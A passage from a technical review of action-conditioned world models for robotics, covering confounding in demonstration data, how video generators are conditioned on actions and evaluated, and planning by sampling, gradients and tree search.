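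The same reasoning reduces how much the recordings must cover. An agent's next position in free space depends on its current position and its action, not on where a distant block is, so the recordings need not include every position of the block. Nam and colleagues show that a model can handle new overall combinations if it has learned each such local rule correctly and the data cover that rule's inputs. They don't claim that expert recordings are enough to learn the rules.

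Success rates also reflect how hard each task is. Most models did better on Avoid-Peg than on Insert-Peg, and the true-state predictors did far better on Cube-Hop than on Cube. Some of the drop on Extract-Peg may come from the task being harder. Training a model on the variants themselves would help show how much of the drop comes from difficulty, but the researchers trained only on the original tasks.

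Predictions responded weakly to substituted actions in situations where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, which is more direct evidence that they had lost their dependence on actions. This happened in all four original tasks, not only Push-T. In Cube, for example, substituting actions changed predictions less when the gripper was low, where the expert mostly moves it vertically. A small change is not necessarily wrong, since some actions do make little difference.

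### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The history h also contains actions. A demonstrator chose the actions in the recordings, but a running agent has chosen its own. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* how this difference misleads sequence models, which are networks trained to continue a series of actions and observations.

In a small example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize. If a program samples an action from this model and feeds it back in as though the expert had chosen it, the model predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box was picked. This prediction is P(prize | a) = 1, but a box picked without knowing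 where the prize is contains it only half the time, so P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2.

In a longer example, a player repeatedly chooses one of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best machine plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. With θ as the identity of the best machine, a the machine played and o the result, treating the action as evidence gives the update

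P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a),

while treating it as an intervention drops the middle factor:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

Suppose the program plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any one other machine, should fall to a third of their previous value, because 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. But the factor P(a | θ) also multiplies those odds by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so they double after a loss.

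Ortega and colleagues show three sample 20-round runs of each method. The program settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs when it treated its past actions as evidence, but found the best machine in all three when it treated them as interventions.

This error is separate from confounding in the training data. It comes from how the program uses its model of the expert, and it can occur even when that model is perfect. If a robot had an accurate model of the demonstrator who feels the cup's weight, its decision to push would raise the model's probability that the cup is heavy from 0.5 to 0.9, although the robot has not touched the cup. A model that includes past actions in its history therefore has to treat all of the agent's own actions as interventions, including those it took several steps ago. Treating them this way makes little difference when the observations already reveal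 what the expert knew.

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train for this. The agent acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done at that point. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the episode continues from the agent's own. This requires an expert to be available throughout training. Recordings can't generally replace the expert, because a recording doesn't include what would have happened after a different action. Another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from a situation with a different hidden fact, even if the data contain every possible sequence.

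### What better data would cost

Choosing actions at random solves both problems, because the choice does not depend on things like the weight of a cup, and every available action sometimes occurs. But random actions take time, wear out hardware and can be dangerous. Finn and Levine's robots needed 50,000 pushes to learn about objects in bins, and steering a car at random in traffic would be too dangerous to allow. Random actions also rarely lead to the situations that matter. For example, an arm that moves at random will hardly ever insert a peg.

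A less demanding compromise is to add noise to a skilled policy. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (Gaggar, Berry and Murphey, 2026) compared three ways of collecting 100,000 simulated interactions for cube pushing and peg insertion: expert demonstrations, demonstrations with random noise added to each action, and data spread uniformly over the workspace. The paper tested the resulting models by nudging an action and comparing the predicted change in the outcome, Δ̂, with the true change, Δ, using the error ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

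Models trained on noisy demonstrations had about 16 per cent less of this error for pushing and 48 per cent less for the peg than models trained on plain demonstrations, and they predicted the state itself about equally well. Models trained on the uniform data did worst on both measures. But the test cases came from a skilled policy's own trajectories, which favours data collected near those trajectories. A planner that moved further from them might benefit more from uniform coverage.

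Noise can also help with confounding if the log records it separately from the demonstrator's intention. It then serves as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by influencing the action. Liao and colleagues combine instruments with proxies, which are measured traces of the hidden factor, to estimate the effects of actions from confounded data. Both instruments and proxies need further assumptions that the data alone can't fully confirm, for example that the proxies carry enough information about the hidden factor.

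Play data, recorded while people operate a robot without a set task, widen coverage because people try many different actions in the same situation. Confounding is still possible, since people can respond to things they see or feel that the camera doesn't record. Recordings of failures add outcomes that careful demonstrations leave out. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) used a simulated maze in which the demonstrator could see when rocks would fall and crossed only when it was safe, so the demonstrations contained no collisions. The researchers added crossings in which they overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait, and some of these ended in collisions. On a real robot, each such crossing could destroy the machine.

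Engineers can instead record what the demonstrator knew. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard correction, back-door adjustment. It estimates an action's effect separately for each value of the recorded confounder, then averages these effects, weighting each by how common that value is in the situation at hand, regardless of which action the demonstrator took. If a force sensor measures the cup's weight, the adjusted estimate is the correct 0.50. But the estimate depends heavily on rare cases. Among 1,000 cups, the demonstrator would push only about 50 light ones, and these would count for half of the estimate. The method also requires knowing what the demonstrator relied on, and skilled people often can't say. A simpler option is to remove the extra information, for instance by having people operate the robot through the same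 camera feed that the model will receive, though they will probably perform the task less well.

### Planning for the worst case

If engineers can't rule out confounding, the recordings still limit how large the effect of an action can be. Whenever the demonstrator took action a, the recorded outcome is the outcome of a. For the remaining cases, the outcome of a could have been anything. This gives the bounds

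P(a | h) P(s' | h, a) ≤ P(s' | h, do(a)) ≤ P(a | h) P(s' | h, a) + 1 − P(a | h),

which are known as Manski bounds. In the first cup example, the demonstrator pushed half the cups and 18 per cent of those fell, so an imposed push would topple between 9 and 59 per cent. The true figure of 50 per cent is inside the interval, but the interval is too wide to be of much use.

The bounds may also not show which action is better. In the example with pushes and shoves, they run from 0.41 to 0.91 for a push and from 0.32 to 0.82 for a shove. A cautious planner that compared the lower bounds would push, even though a shove would succeed more often. Its guarantee would still be valid, since a push works at least 41 per cent of the time.

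Guarantees also weaken over long plans. If the demonstrator took each planned action 90 per cent of the time, and hidden conditions change independently at every step, the recordings can show the result of a ten-step plan in at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of cases. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the demonstrator takes any exact value with probability zero, so the bounds are uninformative without a further assumption. Huang and colleagues assume that similar actions in similar situations have similar results.

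Li and colleagues built the lower bound into a Q-network. The network learns from the observed outcome of the action the demonstrator took, and treats every other action as if it had led to the worst reward and the worst next state. It scored a perfect 21.0 on masked Pong. Across twelve masked Atari games, it matched the demonstrator on average and beat it in seven. This training rule favours actions the demonstrator often took, so some of the success may come from staying close to a strong player's choices.

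Huang and colleagues tested a similar idea on a grid where a short corridor runs beside lava and a hidden wind sometimes blows the agent into it. The demonstrator felt the wind and waited when it was dangerous. Four standard methods learned from the demonstrations that the corridor was safe, and none succeeded in more than 60 per cent of episodes. The pessimistic method always took the longer route and succeeded in 92 per cent, but needed about 39 steps instead of 13. In a second maze, the shortcut crossed three patches of swamp, each passable 70 per cent of the time. Three of the standard methods reached the goal in 34.7 per cent of episodes, close to the 34.3 per cent (0.7³) expected from walking straight in, while the pessimistic method took a detour and always reached the goal.

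In both mazes the demonstrator waited because moving would have been dangerous, so it was right to assume the worst about the moves not taken. If the demonstrator had hesitated for a harmless reason, the bounds would have counted against the shortcut just as heavily. Penalising uncertain predictions would not solve the problem either, because a model trained on a million confounded pushes can predict with very little uncertainty that only 18 per cent of them topple the cup.

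## How actions enter a generative model and how their effects are checked

Engineers often build an action-conditioned world model from a video generator that has learned from internet footage how objects look and move. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of robot recordings. The original generator has no input for robot actions and usually produces all the frames of a clip together, so engineers have to make it generate frames in order, connect each action to the frame it affects, and train it until its predictions depend on the action.

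### Making a video generator run forward in time

In many video generators, attention layers and temporal convolutions pass information between frames. For each frame, an attention layer computes a weighted average of features from every frame in the clip. A temporal convolution combines a frame's features with those of its neighbours, using fixed weights. Both make each frame depend on later frames.

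Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Vid2World*, removed this dependence from DynamiCrafter, a generator with more than a billion parameters. In the attention layers they only had to add a mask that sets the weight of every later frame to zero. The convolutions were harder. Each one computed

w₋₁ z_{t−1} + w₀ z_t + w₁ z_{t+1},

where z_t stands for the features of frame t. Deleting the last term throws away something the generator learned to use. The researchers instead estimated the missing features by extending the line through the two most recent frames, z_{t+1} ≈ 2z_t − z_{t−1}. Substituting this estimate gives

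(w₋₁ − w₁) z_{t−1} + (w₀ + 2w₁) z_t,

which needs only the present and the past, and which starts out close to the original wherever features change steadily.

The training noise also has to change. Video diffusion training normally adds the same amount of noise to every frame of a clip, but a model that generates one frame at a time takes clean past frames and one noisy new frame as input. Vid2World draws the noise level separately for each frame, so training includes this combination among many others. To produce a rollout, the model removes the noise from one frame, adds the result to its history and starts on the next.

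### Giving each frame its action

The action a_t comes between the observations o_t and o_{t+1}, so it should affect frame t+1 and everything after it, but not frame t. Some earlier designs compressed the whole sequence of actions into one vector, the way a generator receives a text prompt. The network then has to infer which part of the vector belongs to which frame, and the rollout can't begin until all the actions are chosen. Vid2World and Dynamic World Simulation, the method proposed in *Pre-Trained Video Generative Models as World Simulators* (He, Zhang et al.), both encode each action separately and attach it to its own frame.

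A small network can encode continuous commands, such as a change in gripper position, by turning a few numbers into a vector as wide as the generator's features. The number of a game button has no meaning in itself, so He and colleagues translate each button into a phrase and pass the phrase through the generator's existing text encoder. Whole-body movements need longer codes. In *Whole-Body Conditioned Egocentric Video Prediction*, Bai, Tran and colleagues predict what a person's head-mounted camera will see from changes in the body's 3D pose, encoded according to how the joints connect.

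The encoded action then has to reach the layers that produce the picture. With concatenation, the engineer appends the action vector a to the features x before some layer. That layer multiplies each part by its own weights and adds the results:

W[x; a] = W_x x + W_a a.

Concatenating an action to the input of a linear layer is equivalent to adding a learned action vector to the layer's output. Vid2World adds the vector directly. Either way, every location in the frame receives the same vector, so later layers have to determine how the action affects each part of the scene, such as the gripper and the wall behind it. If the engineer can draw the action as an image, such as a map of where the joints should go, concatenation can supply different values at different locations.

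In cross-attention, the model compares the features at each location with a set of action vectors and gives that location a weighted average of them, so the region around the left hand can receive mainly the left hand's command. This advantage disappears when each frame has only one action vector, because every location then receives the same vector. If the set contains the actions for the whole clip, the model also needs a mask or time labels to match actions to frames.

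Dynamic World Simulation scales and shifts the activations. In each block of the network, two linear layers compute a scale α_i and a shift β_i from the action for frame i, and the block then computes

x_i + FFN(LayerNorm(x_i) × (1 + α_i) + β_i).

LayerNorm brings the features into a standard range, and FFN is a small network applied at each location. The shift works like the added vector in concatenation. The scale makes the action's influence depend on the picture's content, because it strengthens or weakens active features and leaves a feature at zero unchanged. If some feature responds to a gripper next to an object, a command to close could amplify it there and do little elsewhere. Engineers often initialise the weights of such new layers to zero so that fine-tuning starts from the generator's original behaviour.

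He and colleagues fine-tuned three generators on videos of a robot arm pushing objects. They report the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos and is lower when they are more alike. Their method reduced it from 92.1 to 81.3 for Open-Sora, from 29.6 to 24.1 for Wan2.1 and from 60.8 to 59.6 for iVideoGPT. iVideoGPT, which already took actions as input, improved least. The method therefore works with different architectures, but the comparison did not include concatenation or cross-attention, so it doesn't establish that scaling and shifting works better than either.

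The method also gives more weight in the training error to pixels that change between frames. This helps with a moving arm, but it also gives more weight to changes that the robot's action didn't cause, such as those from a shaking camera or a passer-by.

### Training with and without the action

Action dropout randomly replaces some actions with a blank during training. A single network then learns to predict what follows the history both when the latest action is given and when it is unknown. The second prediction is a passive forecast, which averages over the actions the behaviour policy tends to take.

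When the network generates video, it can compute both predictions and exaggerate the difference between them, a technique called classifier-free guidance. If ε_a is the noise that the network predicts with the action and ε_∅ the noise it predicts without it, the guided prediction is

ε_a + λ(ε_a − ε_∅).

Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary prediction, and larger values push the video further towards whatever distinguishes this action from the average. In a short training run of Vid2World on robot recordings, dropout and guidance together reduced the FVD from 28.6 to 22.4. The methods of converting the convolutions differed by at most 1.3 points without guidance, but with it, estimating the missing features gave an FVD 3.4 points lower than deleting the last term. With longer training, guided frame-by-frame rollouts reached 18.5, about the same as the 18.7 for generating all the frames together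 without guidance. In tests on the game Counter-Strike, more guidance improved the images at first, but too much over-sharpened them.

Guidance also distorts probabilities, which matters more to a planner than sharpness. As Huang and colleagues show, the guided model samples in effect from a distribution proportional to

P(x | h) × [P(x | h, a) / P(x | h)]^{1+λ}.

In the room where people push cups at random, a cup falls with probability 0.10 overall and 0.50 after a push. With λ = 1, the weight for a fall is 0.10 × (0.50/0.10)² = 2.5, and the weight for a standing cup is 0.90 × (0.50/0.90)² ≈ 0.28. The guided model would therefore show a fall after 90 per cent of pushes instead of the correct 50 per cent. A planner that counts outcomes in guided rollouts would greatly overestimate the chance that a push works. Guidance also cannot correct confounding, because the network learns both predictions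 from the same recordings. If the network's output does not depend on its action input, the two predictions are identical and guidance has no effect.

*CAER* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) uses the same difference to decide where to concentrate training. For each clip, the network makes one prediction with the real action and one with a blank, starting from the same noisy frames. The training error at each location is weighted by the size of the difference between the two predictions there, divided by the average difference over the clip. A swaying curtain gets little extra weight, because removing the action hardly changes the prediction for it. In 10 per cent of cases, the method drops the action and weights all locations equally, so the network also keeps learning about places where its predictions do not yet respond to actions.

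Fang and colleagues trained the same 5-billion-parameter generator with and without this weighting in four settings. With the weighting, the overall benchmark score rose from 57.66 to 61.79 for LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and from 62.35 to 63.13 for RoboTwin, which simulates a two-armed robot. It rose from 0.641 to 0.661 for controlling a moving camera and from 0.742 to 0.775 for animating body poses. These scores combine picture quality with control, and control did not always improve. The accuracy of predicted trajectories rose from 0.81 to 0.85 for LIBERO but fell from 0.28 to 0.26 for RoboTwin, and one measure of how well the camera followed its path fell from 0.62 to 0.55.

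The gains also depended on the choice of dropout rate and noise level. Fang and colleagues tried five alternative settings. All five scored below ordinary training on camera control, and four did on RoboTwin. They also acknowledge that their difference is not the effect of an intervention. The noisy frames come from the real future and still contain traces of what the action did, so the difference can at best indicate which parts of the picture depend on the action.

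### Actions inferred from unlabelled video

All of this requires recorded actions, which most video lacks. A latent action model infers substitutes for them. Its encoder receives successive frames o_t and o_{t+1} and compresses the change between them into a small code z_t. Its decoder reconstructs o_{t+1} from o_t and z_t. Because the code is too small to hold a whole picture, the decoder has to take the appearance of the scene from o_t and use the code only for what changed. A world model can then train on ordinary video with these codes in place of actions. Genie, an early system of this kind, learned a small set of discrete codes that a user could select frame by frame to move through a generated game.

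A robot can't use the encoder to choose an action, because the encoder needs the next frame, which doesn't exist yet. Engineers therefore use a smaller set of labelled robot recordings to connect real commands to the world model. For example, they can train a small network to map each command to the code that the encoder inferred from the recorded frames.

*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang et al., 2026) trained a model with latent actions on a large collection of videos of people, then adapted it to robots. The 14-billion-parameter version took 140,000 training updates with latent actions on 256 GPUs, then 50,000 updates on robot recordings.

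The weakness of the approach is that the code is trained only to help reconstruct the next frame. When someone wearing a camera turns their head slightly while reaching for a cup, the turn shifts almost every pixel, but the hand changes only a few. A code that describes the turn therefore reduces the reconstruction error more than one that describes the reach, and the world model learns to take camera motion from its action input. Commands to a robot's arm don't specify camera motion, so they are harder to map to these codes.

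*Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, published in July 2026, measured this leakage in DreamDojo's encoder. The encoder should produce a code close to zero when given the same frame twice, but its median response was 0.527. An image shifted sideways to imitate camera motion produced a median of 0.536. If the two figures are on the same scale, much of the response to the shift may be a constant offset in the codes rather than sensitivity to the camera. Codes for different actions in the same video also resembled each other more than codes for the same action in different videos.

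The remedy, CD-LAM, fine-tunes the encoder with three loss terms. The first weights reconstruction errors on the hands or robot and the objects they handle fifty times as heavily as errors on the background. The second pulls together the codes for the same broad kind of action, such as pouring, and separates the codes for different kinds. The third penalises large codes for unchanged frames and limits how much information the codes carry. After fine-tuning, the median response to an unchanged frame was 0.043, and the response to a sideways shift was 0.096.

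The researchers then tested whether the whole world model followed robot commands better. They tracked points on the robot and the objects it handled, and measured how far the movements in the generated video differed from those in a reference video. They also ran two interventions from a fixed starting frame. In the first, they set the command to zero, which should keep the robot still. In the second, they supplied commands from a different video to see whether the robot would make that video's movements in the new scene. The table shows the average error in pixels.

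| Test | DreamDojo, 2 billion | CD-LAM, 2 billion | DreamDojo, 14 billion | CD-LAM, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands | 12.63 | 8.24 | 11.11 | 7.73 |
| Zero command | 10.71 | 5.03 | 9.36 | 2.18 |
| Commands from another video | 24.36 | 22.55 | 24.82 | 21.11 |

The improvement was large for the zero command and small for transferred commands. Some of the remaining error in the transfer test is probably unavoidable, because the reference is the movement in the other video. The same command can produce a different visible movement if the arm starts in another pose, the camera is elsewhere or the hand touches an object. The comparison may also favour CD-LAM somewhat, because its training and the error measure use the same program to pick out the robot and the objects.

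In a separate experiment, removing the third training term raised the encoder's response to camera shifts about fivefold, as expected, but lowered the error in following robot commands from 17.23 to 16.10 pixels. Removing either of the other two terms increased the error. Reducing the encoder's response to unchanged frames and camera shifts is a sensible goal for an action code, but it did not by itself make the world model more controllable.

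### Checking the predicted effect

A model can produce a smooth, realistic video that doesn't reflect the commanded action. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that demonstrating control requires matched rollouts, in which the requested change appears and everything unrelated to it stays the same. The simplest version starts from the same history, uses the same random noise and changes only the action. If actions that should have different effects produce similar videos, the model isn't using the action input. This test detects only whether the action affects the video, so a model that moved the arm left on every command to go right would still pass.

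To check the direction and size of an action's effect, researchers need a true outcome to compare with the model's prediction. A simulator can supply one for every action. With a physical robot, they have one only for the action the robot took, unless they can reset the scene closely enough to try another. More recordings of an expert are not enough, because a model that ignores the action can fit them too.

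Another check needs no real video of the outcome. An inverse dynamics model trained on real recordings estimates the action from the generated frames, and the researcher compares this estimate with the action supplied. This works well for the robot's own movement but can miss errors in how that movement affects objects. For example, if the generated arm closes its gripper as commanded and the cup then floats up beside it, the estimated action is still correct.

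*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) also executes the recovered actions. It reconstructs a real scene in a simulator and gives the video model an image of the scene and a task description. The model then generates a video of a human hand or a robot doing the task. If the video shows a hand, the benchmark estimates the hand's 3D pose and converts it to movements of a robot gripper. If it shows a robot, an inverse dynamics model recovers the joint commands. A simulated robot carries out the resulting actions, and the benchmark scores each step as well as the final result. The floating cup would fail this test because a simulated gripper that never held the cup would leave it on the table.

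A failure on RoboWM-Bench can also come from the scene reconstruction or the conversion into commands. Because the model receives a task instead of a sequence of actions, the benchmark tests whether the behaviour the model generates would work. A planner needs a model that predicts the right result for an arbitrary action, including a bad one, and RoboWM-Bench does not test this.

Image quality scores are much easier to compute than any of these tests, but they miss most errors of this kind. One common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is a logarithmic measure of the average squared error per pixel. Suppose this error is 0.010, which gives a PSNR of 20 decibels, about the level of the DreamDojo models on robot recordings. If the model also leaves a cup in place that the robot should have moved, adding a squared error of 0.1 on 2 per cent of the pixels, the average rises to 0.012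 and the PSNR falls to 19.2 decibels. A slightly blurrier background would lower the PSNR as much. In the CD-LAM experiments, PSNR accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in how well rollouts followed the commanded movement.

FVD has a different problem. It compares one collection of videos with another and never matches a video to its own action. If a model confused left with right, and the recordings contained both about equally often, its videos could still resemble the real ones as a collection. On the robot recordings used for Vid2World, the score depended little on actions. The original generator had an FVD of 237.6, which fell to 33.7 when it was fine-tuned with language instead of actions, compared with 24.2 when it was fine-tuned with actions.

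### Actions that ought to fail

Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model can learn that a hand approaching an apple nearly always ends with the apple in the crate. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a model still predicts success after actions that should cause failure. It defines optimism bias as the share of these actions after which the model shows the task succeeding, and failure preservation as the remaining share.

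The commands for the GR-1 humanoid robot are lists of 384 numbers, of which 29 control its arms, hands and waist and the rest are always zero. Yang and colleagues took commands that had worked and altered them in six ways:

- halving the hand commands from 40 per cent of the way through, so that the grip is too weak;
- cutting the hand commands almost to zero while the robot carries the object;
- running the hand commands ahead of the arm, so that the hand opens too early;
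- shaking both arms during contact;
- tilting the wrists by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees;
- enlarging the arm's approach by 30 per cent, so that it overshoots.

For models that take text, the researchers described the same faults in words. The benchmark also scores whether objects keep their shape, colour and identity, whether motion follows simple physical rules, and whether the model completes the task when given a good action. Vision-language models do most of the scoring, but the physics score comes mainly from calculations on the tracked paths of objects. The researchers checked the automatic scores against human judgements of 906 generated videos, and the scores agreed with experts on more than 85 per cent of held-out samples.

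The table shows three of the scores for all twelve configurations, in per cent. "GR-1" marks models with further training on that robot's data.

| Model | Input | Object consistency | Task completion | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion | Commands | 21.3 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo GR-1, 2 billion | Commands | 43.3 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion | Commands | 38.7 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
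| DreamDojo GR-1, 14 billion | Commands | 53.0 | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos GR-1, 2 billion | Commands | 30.5 | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos GR-1, 14 billion | Commands | 30.3 | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos GR-1, 14 billion | Text | 10.3 | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | Text | 51.7 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion | Text | 65.2 | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 92.0 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 77.2 | 70.0 | 46.2 |
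| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 85.7 | 100.0 | 35.9 |

Models that generated good images and completed ordinary tasks could still miss failures. Kling completed every ordinary task but preserved only 36 per cent of the failures. The 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo trained on GR-1 data completed 92 per cent of the ordinary tasks and preserved 13 per cent of the failures. Training the smaller DreamDojo on GR-1 data raised its task completion from 14 to 92 per cent but lowered its failure preservation from 49 to 23 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on successes improves ordinary execution without teaching the model what failure looks like.

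The drop is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that can rarely show a success will show some failures correctly for that reason alone. The success and failure scores are also hard to reconcile. Before GR-1 training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18 per cent of ordinary tasks, yet it was scored as optimistic about 87 per cent of the actions that should fail. This may be because the benchmark compares each altered rollout with the ordinary one, so a model that ignores the alteration may count as optimistic even if neither video shows a success.

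The table also cannot show whether text models predict failure better than models that take commands. The text version of the early-release test states that the robot lets go of the apple before reaching the crate, so the model only has to depict what the sentence describes. A model that receives joint commands has to predict from them that the apple will fall.

The benchmark also assumes that every altered action would fail under correct physics. That is a safe assumption when the hand opens in mid-air, but a weaker grip might still hold a light object. The test set appears small as well. All but one of the failure scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 cases per model, so the gap between 23.1 and 12.8 per cent would be only four videos. Chance is a less likely explanation for the low scores of all six models that take commands. The best of them still showed success after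 about half of the actions meant to fail, and a planner relying on such a model would have trouble telling a good grasp from a bad one.

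## How an agent plans by trying actions inside the model

An agent with an action-conditioned world model can predict what several action sequences would lead to and carry out the one with the best predicted result. If the goal is a picture, such as a photograph of a cup on a shelf, the planner encodes it as z_g and looks for the actions that solve

min over a_t, …, a_{t+H−1} of E[dist(ẑ_{t+H}, z_g)].

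The horizon H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. ẑ_{t+H} is the model's prediction of the encoded scene after the last action, dist measures how far that prediction is from the goal, and E averages over any randomness in the predictions. If the task has rewards, the planner maximises the predicted total reward instead. Zhu relates this approach to certainty equivalence, in which a planner treats its learned model as if it were the real environment.

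A planner that tries actions inside a world model has four parts. A proposer supplies candidate action sequences, the world model predicts the result of each, and a scorer turns each prediction into a number. A replanning rule sets how much of the best sequence the agent carries out before it observes and plans again. Any of the four can be at fault when a robot misses a cup. The proposer may never have tried the right movement, the model may have mispredicted its result, the scorer may have ranked another movement higher, or the robot may have kept following an old plan after the cup moved.

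### Searching by sampling

Many planners search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) sets out as a short loop:

1. Choose a normal distribution for the actions, often with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw N action sequences from it.
3. Roll out each sequence in the model and score the result.
4. Keep the K sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elites.
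5. Replace the mean and spread of the distribution with those of the elites.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the final mean.

Suppose a block is at position 0, the goal is position 6, and the planner has three moves. The model predicts the block's final position by adding the moves, and the planner tries to minimize the squared distance between that position and 6. In the first round, the planner draws five candidate sequences of three moves.

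| Moves | Predicted position | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | 3 | 9 |
| (2, 1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| (−1, 2, 1) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 2, 2) | 7 | 1 |
| (0, −2, 1) | −1 | 49 |

The best two action sequences are (2, 1, 2), which stops short of 6 in the model, and (3, 2, 2), which goes past it. Their mean, (2.5, 1.5, 2), reaches exactly 6.

The spread of the elites is 0.5 for each of the first two moves and 0 for the third. If the search continued, it would never vary the third move again, because two candidates happened to agree on it. Real planners reduce this risk by drawing more samples. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) samples 300 candidates per round and keeps 30. The planner in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) moves the mean and spread only halfway towards those of the elites in each round.

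The agent now carries out the first move, 2.5, but the real block travels only 2.0. The two moves left in the plan would take it to 5.5 even if the model were right from here on. An agent that replans from 2.0 needs 4 more, for example two moves of 2. Replanning after each move is known as model predictive control, and it helps even if the model never improves. If the real block always travels 80 per cent of the commanded distance, the original plan leaves it at 4.8. Replanning after each move, with the remaining distance split evenly over the remaining moves, takes it to 5.52.

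Averaging the elites worked because the moves add up. If an obstacle stood in the way, half of the elites might go round it on the left and half on the right, and their average would run into it. *ELVIS* avoids this by keeping a mixture of several distributions, so that different good plans stay separate. Another option is to return the best single candidate, which a CEM variant called iCEM does, among other changes. In *Search or Scoring?* (2026), iCEM raised the number of successes in 96 tests from 62 to 71 with one world model and from 68 to 78 with another, using the same number of candidates. The paper still attributes 33 of the 43 remaining failures to the search rather than the scorer.

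iCEM's advantage does not hold everywhere. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) compared four sampling planners, allowing each 9,000 candidates per plan. When the planners searched over raw actions, iCEM did worse than ordinary CEM on most tasks. When they searched over learned codes for short stretches of movement, the simplest planner was the best or close to the best on three of the four tasks with distant goals, even though it only drew one set of random samples and picked the best without refining them. This suggests that better initial candidates can make up for a cruder search.

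### Gradients, trees and proposals from a policy

Most learned world models are neural networks, so a computer can calculate how the predicted cost L would change if each action changed slightly. A gradient planner starts from one sequence and repeatedly updates every action in it:

a_t ← a_t − η ∂L/∂a_t,

where η sets the size of the step. For the block, L = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 6)², and the derivative for every move is 2(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 6). Starting from three moves of 0 with η = 0.1, the first update makes each move 1.2, for a predicted position of 3.6. The second takes the position to 5.04.

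Gradient-based planning takes less computation because the planner improves one action sequence instead of comparing hundreds, but it needs a cost function that changes smoothly with the actions. Suppose the cost depends only on where the block ends up, and the planned push stops a centimetre short of the block. Pushing a millimetre further doesn't change the cost, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the planner how to adjust the push. CEM might still sample a push that makes contact.

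*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient planning with CEM on four simulated navigation and pushing tasks. CEM needed at least 200 candidates and 10 rounds to do well, and took about ten times as long as gradient planning. In a U-shaped maze, with features from a standard image encoder, gradient planning reached 35 per cent of the goals and CEM reached 88 per cent. After the researchers retrained the representation to make distances in it more regular, both methods reached 94 per cent. Gradient planning therefore suits tasks where time is short and the cost function is well behaved.

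Tree search suits agents with only a few possible actions, such as the buttons of a game. The planner predicts the result of every first action, then of every second action from each of those results, so sequences that begin alike share their early predictions. If the block can move 0, 1 or 2 at each turn, there are 27 sequences of three moves. Rolling out each one separately takes 81 predictions, while the tree takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. The planner can also abandon branches, such as those that start with a move of 0 when the goal is beyond 4, the furthest the block can then get. MuZero combines tree search with a learned model and uses learned value estimates to focus on promising branches.

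A robot arm has too many possible actions for a plain tree search. If a command consists of seven numbers and the planner allows only three settings for each, every step has 3⁷ = 2,187 branches. But a tree can also branch on outcomes, so a plan can be to push a cup gently, then shove it only if it is still upright. CEM and gradient planners search over action sequences that can't include such a condition, although replanning partly makes up for this.

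If the agent has a competent policy, the planner can take a few proposals from it and use the model only to choose among them. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, used a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. At every step, the policy proposed eight action sequences and the world model predicted the states each would produce. The robot then carried out the first step of the sequence whose predicted states came closest to the target. Using more than sixteen proposals did not improve results further.

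A ranking method can guard against replacing the policy's own choice with a worse action. *EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three separately trained models to score each of five proposals, including the action the policy would have carried out anyway. The selection rule takes the models' disagreement into account, and another network estimates whether switching away from the policy's choice is likely to help or do harm. A planner can also improve the proposals instead of only choosing among them, as in *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

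Ranking depends on the policy proposing something useful. If each of eight proposals would succeed with probability 0.3, independently of the others, at least one would succeed 94 per cent of the time. If the probability were 0.01, the figure would be 8 per cent, and no scorer could raise the success rate above that. Real proposals from one policy tend to resemble each other, which lowers both figures. On tasks with new objects or movements, Alrasheed and colleagues found that the policy almost never succeeded, whether or not a world model chose among its proposals. Ranking therefore suits a slow model and a policy that is right fairly often. CEM is more useful when there is no such policy and predictions take little compute.

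### Where the score comes from

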